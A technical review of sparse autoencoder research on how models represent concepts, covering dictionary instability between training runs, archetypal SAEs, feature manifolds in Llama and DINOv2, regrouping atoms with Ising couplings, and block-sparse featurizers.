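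The SAE's training data also affects where atoms go. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models that represent images and text in one space, and varied the training mixture from five images per text to five texts per image. Mixtures with more images produced more atoms for images, although the underlying model never changed and the most heavily used atoms stayed much the same. The number of atoms in a region is therefore a poor measure of how much of a model's space is used for a topic.

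Apollo Research makes a more general version of this point in a post on feature geometry. It imagines a space in which the distance between any two sentences matches their difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and other boats, so the space would contain clusters. But the clusters would result from how the space was organised and what people write about, and listing them would not explain the organisation. If training an SAE resembles clustering, its atoms may be by-products in the same way.

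### Dictionaries that change between runs

An arrangement of atoms can describe the model only if a second SAE would find a similar arrangement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 atoms, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their atoms. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

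*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in vision models. Its stability score is the average cosine similarity between the atoms of two dictionaries, paired to make that average as high as possible. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored 0.54. The paper interprets this, to a first approximation, as half the atoms surviving and the other half being replaced by unrelated ones. But the score would be the same if every atom had rotated by about 57°.

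An archetypal SAE addresses this by making every atom a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of tokens is impractical, so the method first uses k-means to reduce the activations to a set of centroids $C$, then learns the dictionary as $D = WC$, where $W$ holds the weights. A relaxed version, $D = WC + \Lambda$, adds a small correction that lets atoms move slightly outside the region the centroids enclose. The 32,000-atom DINOv2 dictionary is archetypal and uses 128,000 centroids.

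The relaxed version raised stability to 0.93 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. It also did better on a test with known answers, which used collages of four objects to check whether each object had its own atom. Its accuracy on DINOv2 was 94%, compared with 81% for TopK.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the stability result. The archetypal runs behind it all started with their atoms set equal to the same centroids, so their dictionaries were identical before training, while the TopK runs started from different random dictionaries. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different starting points, on the small language model Pythia-160m, the constraint did not improve stability. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run (1 minus their cosine) was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and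 0.17 for TopK. High agreement between archetypal runs is therefore no longer good evidence that they have found the model's own concepts, though the constraint may still have other benefits, such as the collage result.

The constraint also changes the statistics that researchers use to describe a dictionary's shape. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured both kinds of SAE on DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms:

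| Measure | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Stability between runs | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Largest absolute cosine between two atoms | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.9 |
| Effective rank | 372 | 310 |

Stable rank is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, so it depends heavily on the most used axis. That axis accounts for 0.7% of the atoms' squared length in the TopK dictionary and 17% in the archetypal one. Effective rank, which takes all the singular values into account, differs much less. The two SAEs reconstruct the same activations equally well, so the difference in stable rank (142 versus 6) comes from the method and not from DINOv2, although Fel, Lubana and colleagues regard the low stable rank as a sign of better structure.

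A nonzero average activation is a likely cause. If the activations are not centred on the origin, every weighted average of them shares the same offset, so the atoms look alike even if they otherwise differ. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.30 between k-means centroids of DINOv2 activations, which fell to zero when they subtracted the mean. *Archetypal SAE* describes standardising the activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

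The archetypal constraint may therefore cause some of the clustering and the falling singular values in the 32,000-atom dictionary. A shared offset can't explain all of the dictionary's structure, because atoms that all leaned in the same direction could not form opposite pairs. Training an unconstrained SAE of the same size on centred activations would show which of the statistics remain.

Instability appears to affect some parts of a dictionary much more than others. On SigLIP2, a model of images and text, Papadimitriou and colleagues found a stability of only 0.16 across all 4,096 atoms, but 0.92 across the 512 most used, which carried about 99% of the total coefficient weight. Many of the rarely used atoms had clear meanings, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, but each run found a different selection of them. The frequent concepts are therefore a safer basis for claims about arrangement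 than the rare ones.

The other result comes from a language model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most atoms reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the reappearing ones accounted for most of the reconstruction. The atoms that failed to reappear still spanned similar subspaces from run to run, as if the SAEs were describing the same region with different axes. But these subspaces were large, with an effective rank of around 60% of the layer's width. The overlap should therefore be compared with the roughly 60% of variance that a random subspace of that size would capture from evenly spread vectors, rather than with zero.

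Researchers are also trying to make training more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each atom's encoder weights to its decoder direction and reports better agreement between runs on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Another option is to compare atoms by the inputs that activate them instead of by their directions. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) matches atoms from separately trained SAEs by how similarly they rank the same images, and treats each atom only as a candidate feature.

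### Three scales of structure in a language model

The best-known claims about the overall arrangement of a dictionary come from work on language models. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports structure at three scales, named after atoms, brains and galaxies, in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, where the step from man to woman should match the step from king to queen. Their search among SAE atoms found "mostly noise". In the model's activations for words, they found that irrelevant properties, especially word length, distorted the shapes. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, made the parallelograms much clearer. But the method uses the labels to choose directions that group each relation tightly, so the improvement needs checking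 on word pairs that weren't used to choose them. The result also concerns activations, so it doesn't show that the dictionary contains parallelograms.

The evidence at the middle scale is stronger. Li and colleagues grouped 16,000 atoms by how often they fired within the same 256-token stretch of text, without using their directions. One group fired mainly on code and mathematics. These groups matched groups based on cosine similarity better than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted an atom's group from its direction also beat the same classifier on random directions, by 74 standard deviations. These results rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how strong the link between firing together and direction is, and neither control tests whether linear reconstruction produces it.

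The DINOv2 study found no modules, but the two studies counted co-occurrence differently, so their results may not conflict. Fel, Wang and colleagues counted atoms that fired on the same token. Only eight atoms can be active on a token, so one atom may keep another that represents something similar from firing. Li and colleagues counted atoms that fired anywhere in the same passage. The equivalent count for DINOv2 would include atoms that fire anywhere in the same image, so atoms for a rabbit's ears and its paws would count as occurring together.

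At the largest scale, the eigenvalues of the atoms' covariance fell roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. The slope was −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. The eigenvalues of the activations fell much more slowly. In this model, then, variance was spread considerably less evenly across directions in the dictionary than in the activations it came from, so the dictionary's shape was not a substitute for theirs.

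### Structure that high dimensions give for free

Li and colleagues did compare their results with random vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such a comparison would undermine two well-known findings about categories and hierarchies: that certain concept vectors are orthogonal, and that categories form polytopes (solid shapes with flat faces and a corner for each member). According to the article, both are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and appear even in settings where they should not.

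In 768 dimensions, more than 99% of random pairs of vectors have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, which puts them within 6° of a right angle. Polytopes also arise easily by chance. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, so a model's vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile will almost certainly form one, as would four vectors for unrelated words. Consistent with this account, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that SAE atoms were closer to orthogonal in models with more dimensions, as random vectors would be.

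The objection undermines the use of the DINOv2 study's many near-zero cosines as support for the linear representation hypothesis, since random vectors have them too. It does not explain the clusters and opposite pairs, which are rarer among random vectors. The main alternative explanation for those is still the effects of SAE training.

### Images and text in one space

In vision-language models, the dictionary's evidence from firing and from direction seems to conflict. These models represent a picture and its caption as vectors in the same space and learn to place matching pairs close together. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on four of them, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings (one vector for each whole image or caption) from captioned photographs.

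They gave each atom a modality score, the share of its activity that comes from images:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

In all four models, atoms with scores near 0 or 1 accounted for almost all the activity. Someone looking only at when atoms fire would conclude that images and text share very little.

Most atoms fired for only images or only captions, but their directions did not always separate the two. The researchers used each atom as a classifier and measured how well an embedding's position along the atom separated images from captions. Many of the most used atoms separated them almost perfectly. A substantial number did little better than chance, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2, so these atoms were nearly orthogonal to the difference between images and captions.

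Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's encoder, which keeps only the highest values. Suppose captions score half a standard deviation higher than images along some atom, and both follow a normal distribution. The best possible threshold would tell them apart only 60% of the time. But if the atom fires only above three standard deviations from the image average, captions will set it off more than four times as often as images. A stricter threshold would raise that ratio further. Because a small difference in position can produce a large difference in firing, separate firing records are weaker evidence of separate regions in any model.

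The researchers gave each pair of image and text atoms a "bridge score" by multiplying how often the two fire together on matching images and captions by the cosine between them. High scores connected, for example, an atom for surfboards in pictures with a cluster of related descriptions in captions. The embeddings still formed two groups, with images closer to other images than to text. A high bridge score therefore identifies a direction that the two groups share, but the distance between the groups, and whether any embeddings lie between them, has to be measured on the embeddings directly.

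## How one continuous concept is split across many directions

The opposite pairs of atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary, such as vertical and horizontal lines, suggest that several atoms may describe one concept. If line orientation forms a ring in the activations, an SAE has to rebuild the ring from straight directions, which it can do in more than one way. Bhalla and colleagues give the most developed account of these ways.

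### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Their account starts from a model of activations called the additive mixture of manifolds. Suppose a network has $m$ concept manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_m$, each occupying only a few dimensions. An activation is then

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} p_i,$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input and $p_i$ is a point on the $i$-th manifold, as it lies in the feature space. For a patch that shows a slanted brown edge, the activation might be the sum of a point on an orientation manifold and a point on a colour manifold. The activations therefore lie in a Minkowski sum. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

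A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of parameters needed to specify a point on it, and its embedding dimension $k_i$ is the dimension of the flat subspace that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle specifies a point, but an embedding dimension of 2. Since atoms are straight, the embedding dimension determines how many are needed to span the manifold.

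Bhalla and colleagues treat this model as a hypothesis about real networks. Fel and colleagues adopt it for vision in *Structuring Sparsity*, also as a hypothesis.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ to precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k$ atoms, where $k$ is the manifold's embedding dimension, such that

$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x) D_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

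The group must be small, and the encoder must use the same group everywhere on the manifold. The codes then act as coordinates that change continuously as $x$ moves.

If more than $k$ atoms are available, training can instead tile the manifold, assigning different atoms to different parts of it. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, the parts barely overlap, so one atom turns off and the next turns on as $x$ moves along the manifold. The eight narrow edge detectors described earlier would shatter a ring. In dilution, several atoms fire at each point and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. Neighbouring groups overlap heavily, but the total number of atoms is much larger than $k$.

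All three are compatible with accurate reconstruction, so a high R² doesn't show which of them an SAE has learned.

### What the recovery theorem guarantees

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under three conditions. The manifold lies in a flat subspace of dimension $k$ (a count of dimensions here, not of active atoms), and:

1. Some $k$ atoms of the dictionary span exactly that subspace.
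2. The coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, is below $1/(2k-1)$.
3. The SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most $\lambda$.

An ideal sparse decoder using this dictionary then captures the manifold with an error of order $\lambda$. When the coherence $\mu$ is low, the wrong atoms are nearly perpendicular to the right ones and can't substitute for them, so a search for a sparse code finds the right $k$ atoms. The error bound grows as $\mu$ approaches the limit.

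The first condition assumes much of what a researcher would want to establish, since nothing in SAE training ensures that such a group of atoms exists. The second is strict, with a coherence limit of 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a manifold with four embedding dimensions. The largest absolute cosine between atoms was 0.73 in the 2,000-atom TopK SAE that Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained on DINOv2, so the theorem doesn't apply to concepts with two or more embedding dimensions in that dictionary. The SAE may still capture them, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

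The theorem also concerns an ideal decoder rather than the SAE's own encoder. The proof relies on orthogonal matching pursuit, which chooses atoms one at a time and refits all the coefficients after each choice. An SAE's encoder just multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix $W$ and applies a simple nonlinearity. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that such an encoder cannot always find the right code, even when a better algorithm could. If codes have $N$ entries and activations have only $M < N$, the products $Wx$ lie in a subspace of the code space with at most $M$ dimensions, and a fixed nonlinearity cannot map all of them to the correct sparse codes.

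An SAE could therefore have learned suitable atoms for a ring while its encoder activates the wrong ones. To check, a researcher can keep the dictionary and recompute the codes with matching pursuit. If a compact group of atoms then appears, the encoder was selecting the wrong atoms.

### Four atoms on a circle

The proof allows positive and negative coefficients, but most SAEs allow only non-negative ones. They therefore need two atoms pointing in opposite directions to represent a two-way axis, as *AbsTopK* (2025) also notes. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the two atoms in such a pair never fire together.

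An SAE can exactly reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin using the same four atoms, which point along $+x$, $-x$, $+y$ and $-y$. At most two are active for any point. For example, the point at 150° is $(-0.87, 0.5)$, which the SAE can reconstruct with a coefficient of 0.87 on the $-x$ atom and 0.5 on the $+y$ atom.

The angles between the four atoms don't show that they belong together. Opposite atoms have a cosine of −1, and the other pairs have a cosine of 0. An unrelated atom whose cosine with $+x$ is 0.05 is therefore more similar to $+x$ than any of its three partners are, so grouping atoms by cosine similarity would separate the four. Using the absolute cosine would join $+x$ to $-x$ but still leave the $x$ pair apart from the $y$ pair.

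This example also falls outside the theorem. Two atoms with non-negative coefficients reach only the wedge between them, so a centred circle needs at least three atoms. Among any three atoms in a plane, some pair has an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 1/3. The four atoms also do not meet the definition of capture, which allows only two atoms for a circle. Since they meet its other conditions, a limit of $2k$ atoms would suit non-negative codes better.

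The example suggests a way to test whether DINOv2's vertical and horizontal atoms are half of such a group. If they are, the dictionary should also contain an opposite pair for the two diagonals, roughly perpendicular to the first pair. Each diagonal atom should fire together with the vertical atom on some intermediate orientations and with the horizontal atom on others.

### A benchmark with known manifolds

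To see which outcome training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from eight known types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled all 48 manifolds to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a very small amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these activations, varying the number of active atoms from 3 to 25.

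They measured capture with a restricted R². For each manifold, they selected the few atoms whose directions best explained its contribution, set all other coefficients to zero, and calculated how much of the contribution the selected atoms reconstructed. A manifold is captured if this R² is near 1 when the number of selected atoms equals the manifold's embedding dimension.

The restricted R² was highest with about four active atoms. With fewer active atoms, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and the SAE shattered each manifold across them. With many more, several redundant atoms fired at each point, which diluted the manifolds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* instead places dilution between shattering and capture, so the order of the three depends on whether they are ranked by the number of active atoms or by how much neighbouring points share active atoms.

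The peak at four probably marks the best compromise available to a TopK SAE rather than full capture of the manifolds. The manifolds have about 2.6 embedding dimensions on average, so the four in each activation have between 10 and 11 in total. An SAE with four active atoms can't give each manifold a complete set of coordinates. In a similar benchmark, Fel and colleagues recovered only about 53% of the variance of individual manifolds with a TopK SAE, compared with 93–97% using block-sparse featurizers.

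The benchmark is easier than a real network in one respect. Its 48 manifolds have 126 embedding dimensions in total, just below the 128 available, so they don't have to share dimensions. Real networks probably represent many more concepts than they have dimensions for, which would make the manifolds harder to separate.

### Results from Llama 3.1 8B

The test on real activations uses a language model, so it is only indirect evidence about vision. Bhalla and colleagues studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers. They wrote prompts that varied one quantity at a time, such as the temperature in "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside". PCA showed a circle for days of the week, a helix for years and a curved surface for colours. When they moved activations between neighbouring points on these shapes, the model's answers changed smoothly, so the shapes affect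 its behaviour.

The experiments used five kinds of SAE trained on 500 million tokens of text: standard ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which sets the number of active atoms for a whole batch) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the analysis included only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

On average across architectures and manifolds, the SAEs did not capture the manifolds compactly. The restricted R² kept rising well after the number of atoms passed the manifold's embedding dimension. Individual atoms fired on limited, overlapping stretches of a manifold, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of years, some atoms responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. On the temperature manifold, an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects"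 fired at one end and an atom for extreme heat fired at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the atoms belong to one continuous scale.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability between training runs, because many different sets of tiles can cover the same manifold. The SAEs they compared matched weakly in the directions of their atoms but strongly in their codes for inputs from a single manifold. A comparison on random text gave only a weak match, but this is an imperfect control because prompts that share a template probably activate far fewer atoms than random text does. Related prompts with no continuous variable would be a better control.

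### Regrouping the atoms

If an SAE has spread a manifold over many atoms, a researcher needs to find out which atoms belong together. Counting how often they fire together is a natural start, but two atoms can do so because they describe the same manifold or because their concepts often appear in the same input. To separate direct from indirect links, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

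1. **Binarise the codes.** Set $s_i = +1$ if atom $i$ fires on an input and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't.
2. **Fit the model.** Give each firing pattern $s$ a log-probability of $\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j$, up to a constant, and find the numbers $h_i$ and $J_{ij}$ that best describe the firing records. Each $h_i$ accounts for how often an atom fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link between two atoms given the states of all the others, and is zero if they are then independent.
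3. **Read the signs.** Positive couplings throughout a small group indicate capture. Negative couplings throughout a large group indicate shattering, because each atom excludes the others. A mixture in a large group indicates dilution.
4. **Find communities.** Apply a clustering algorithm to the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, so that atoms that avoid one another can still end up in the same group.
5. **Check each group.** Run PCA on the group's codes and see whether a few components account for most of the variance.

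In the four-atom circle, the two opposite pairs would have negative couplings and the four adjacent pairs would have positive ones, because each atom fires only when the circle is present. The strong couplings would put all four atoms in one community, which cosine similarity could not do. But the mixed signs resemble those of dilution, so in SAEs with non-negative codes, the signs alone can't distinguish dilution from compact capture.

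On the synthetic data, the couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly with roughly 8 to 16 active atoms, and decoding each group of atoms reproduced the manifolds' shapes. The nine-atom test on Llama described earlier, with atoms for colours, days and temperature, compared five similarity measures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one atom fires given that another does) gave the clearest groups. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths both failed, and pointwise mutual information was not among the best. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising couplings and is much simpler to compute, so this test doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra work.

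They then ran the full procedure on a BatchTopK SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. The procedure found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not known about, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. These results show that the method can find manifolds, but not how many it misses or how many of its groups are spurious.

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution". Atoms that respond to several concepts make the firing records less clear, and diluted manifolds do not form well-defined communities. The method is therefore least reliable in the situation they found in Llama. Goodfire, where much of the team works, says it is developing architectures to find manifolds directly. Applying the method to the large DINOv2 dictionary would also take a lot of computation, because it needs a coupling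 for every pair of atoms.

Replacing directions with points, as SpaDE does, would not solve the problem. A point-based SAE rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of landmarks, which must lie near complete activations. If every activation is the sum of a point on one ring and a point on another, covering 12 positions on each ring takes 144 landmarks, whereas an SAE that uses directions needs only four atoms per ring. Each landmark also represents a combination of the two concepts, and no subset of landmarks traces either ring on its own.

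### What happens in larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary might fix dilution by providing more atoms, or make it worse by allowing finer tiles. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 atoms on points from a circle. Each increase slightly reduced the training loss, although four atoms can already span the circle. Shorter tiles let each atom fire less often, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

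This could leave rare concepts without atoms. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a manifold with $n$ atoms falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of concepts an SAE finds grows in proportion to its dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because common manifolds take up most of the additional atoms. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single manifold and many one-dimensional concepts, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million concepts.

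Whether this happens in real SAEs depends partly on whether concepts vary in strength. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the origin, some SAEs kept improving as atoms were added, up to at least 10,000. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, they stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis, as in the four-atom solution for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic but leave open which case applies to real networks. Varying strength seems plausible for edges in images, which differ in contrast as well as orientation.

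The synthetic benchmark may produce more tiling than real activations would. Most of Bhalla and colleagues' manifolds are hollow or thin, with no separate variation in strength, and Michaud and colleagues found that tiling helps on this kind of data. The Llama SAEs were still diluted, but Michaud and colleagues studied each manifold on its own, without interference from other concepts.

One piece of evidence for such splitting in vision models comes from an SAE with 7,680 atoms trained on an early layer of InceptionV1. A substantial share of its atoms had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. These neighbours could be tiling a continuous concept, with each atom covering slightly different orientations, but they could also be duplicates, which this type of SAE does little to prevent. Comparing the orientations that neighbouring atoms respond to could distinguish the two, because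 duplicates would respond to the same ones.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied how the shape of the whole activation cloud affects reconstruction. They used 844 published SAEs covering every layer of the language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew, and compared this rate with the cloud's intrinsic dimension and curvature. Larger dictionaries helped less in layers where the cloud was more strongly curved. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers, but the geometric measures were closely correlated there, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

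To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, they trained TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds in which the two varied independently. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature for 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary, accounting for 51% of the variation, compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. The largest dictionary had only 4,096 atoms, so the remaining error might continue to fall slowly with more. Still, the results suggest that adding atoms is an inefficient way to represent a curved manifold.

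### Whether the atoms or the manifold come first

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue the opposite, that models have a fixed set of basic one-dimensional features and that larger SAEs recover more of them. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and comparison. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms, about 70% of the atoms had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew, then returned in even larger ones. If larger SAEs only divided manifolds into smaller pieces, far fewer atoms should have a match in every larger SAE.

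Peng and colleagues accept that manifolds exist but explain them as patterns in how basic features fire. They took 12 atoms related to months and ran PCA on the atoms' codes for all 366 dates. The codes formed a manifold even without the atoms' directions. Because they chose the atoms by inspection, the result shows that such groups exist but doesn't establish that they are typical.

Both accounts predict overlapping atoms for the months, so evidence from dates can't distinguish them. Months also have names and boundaries, which could keep the atoms stable even if the underlying manifold is continuous. Orientation, which InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to, has no such boundaries and would be a better test. If SAEs trained from different starting points always placed their atoms at the same angles, that would favour basic features, whereas angles that shifted freely between runs would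 favour a continuous manifold.

Vision SAEs can also split a concept for a reason unrelated to curvature. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that standard training computes the loss on each image patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches would not change the loss, so training does not encourage an SAE to use the same atom across a lawn or a ceiling. They designed an SAE that divides each patch's code into a smooth part, estimated from neighbouring patches, and a local part for details such as edges.

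They tested it on DINOv2 by finding the atom that best detected each labelled class of object or surface. For TopK SAEs, the average F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear classifier's. The atoms also followed the boundaries of image regions more closely, but reconstruction became less accurate, mainly for fine spatial detail. The change concerns only the layout of patches, yet it reduced the fragmentation, so finding several atoms for one visual concept is not enough to show that the concept lies on a curved manifold.

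## Fitting concepts that have several dimensions

Regrouping an SAE's atoms after training works worst when the SAE has spread a concept over many atoms. An alternative is to fix the groups before training and have the atoms in each group switch on together. One group can then cover a whole plane or a larger subspace.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how expensive single directions can be. Take a concept whose activations, at a distance $t$ from the origin, fill at least a small patch of a $d$-dimensional subspace. If an SAE can use only $k < d$ atoms for the concept at a time, keeping every error below $\varepsilon$ requires at least

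$$C\,(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For $d = 3$ and $k = 1$, halving the permitted error quadruples this minimum. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a fixed set of $d$ atoms reconstructs the concept exactly. Even then, they show, a penalty on the total size of the coefficients rewards an SAE for adding more atoms than it needs. That second result does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

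### How a block-sparse featurizer works

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues apply an older statistical idea, block sparsity, to vision models. A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) divides its atoms into $G$ blocks of $b$ atoms each, and processes an activation $x$ in four steps:

1. Encode $x$ with a linear map, which gives each block a code $z_g$ of $b$ numbers. These can be negative.
2. Measure the norm of each block's code, $\|z_g\|_2$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
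3. Keep the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and set the others to zero.
4. Decode by adding up the contributions $z_g D_g$ of the remaining blocks, where the rows of $D_g$ are the block's atoms.

Suppose three blocks of size 2 have the codes $(3, -4)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. Their norms are 5, about 1.4 and 2, so with $k = 2$ the procedure keeps the first and third blocks, with both coordinates unchanged. When the block size $b$ is 1, the procedure reduces to a TopK SAE whose coefficients can be negative.

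Selecting blocks by their norm lets a single block represent a whole concept. On a ring centred on the origin, the norm is the same everywhere, so the block can stay active all the way round while its two coordinates change. With a rectifier such as ReLU, the codes could not be negative, and a block of two perpendicular atoms would cover only a quarter of its plane. The SAE in the circle example used four atoms for this reason, whereas a block with signed codes needs two.

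Fel and colleagues also derive the method from an assumption about the data. Suppose the dictionary is known and each concept is absent with probability $1 - \pi$. When present, it contributes a point drawn evenly from a $b$-dimensional ball $B_R$ of radius $R$, and the activation also includes Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable code then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - zD\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Big(\tfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\Big),$$

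where $\|z\|_{2,0}$ is the number of active blocks. The penalty charges for switching a block on and nothing for where the point lies inside it. It therefore favours finding the right subspace, but has no preference between a ring, a disk and a shapeless cloud within that subspace. Researchers have to look at the points to tell which it is.

The BSF has three versions. The vanilla version trains the encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version uses the same atoms for both, with one learned scaling factor, and forces the atoms within each block to be perpendicular and of length 1. Distances between a block's codes then equal distances between its contributions, so the coordinates can't squash a ring into an ellipse, as they can in the vanilla version.

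The group-lasso version replaces the fixed count $k$ with a learned threshold $\theta$ for each block, and shrinks each block's code $z_g$ to $\max(1 - \theta/\|z_g\|_2,\, 0)\, z_g$. A threshold of 1 would shrink $(3, -4)$ to $(2.4, -3.2)$ and remove any block with a norm below 1. The number of active blocks can therefore vary from token to token. Training penalizes the sum of the block norms to keep that number low.

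Fel and colleagues interpret a trained block by using the norm to show where in an image the concept is present and running PCA on the contributions to show how the concept varies. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes a DINOv3 block for arches. Patches at the foot of an arch lie at one end of the block's cloud of points and patches at the top lie at the other, in both viaducts and church naves.

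### Mixtures and sums

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) also gives each unit several dimensions, but it divides the feature space into regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted MFAs to two language models. In their model, each activation comes from a single component $c$:

$$x = \mu_c + W_c z + \epsilon.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_c$ span a local subspace, $z$ gives the position in that subspace, and $\epsilon$ is noise. For a new activation, the method calculates each component's responsibility, the probability that that component produced the activation. It then reconstructs the activation by averaging the components' reconstructions, weighted by responsibility.

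Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with between 1,000 and 32,000 components, each with ten local dimensions, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some components were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a theme such as film genres. In most settings, moving activations towards a component's centre steered the models better than using SAE atoms did. But broad concepts such as emotions stretched over several neighbouring components, so an MFA can split a large concept into pieces much as an SAE does.

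A mixture differs from a BSF mainly in that it generates each activation from one component, whereas a BSF adds several parts together. Suppose colour moves an activation along the horizontal axis and shape moves it along the vertical axis, each between −1 and 1. If the two add, the activations fill a square. A mixture with one component per axis, both centred on the origin, can generate only a cross. Both components are equally likely to have generated the point $(1, 1)$. The mixture uses these probabilities as weights, which must add up to 1, so it reconstructs the point as roughly $(0.5, 0.5)$. A third component could cover the whole square, but only by describing colour and shape jointly, as SpaDE's landmarks do.

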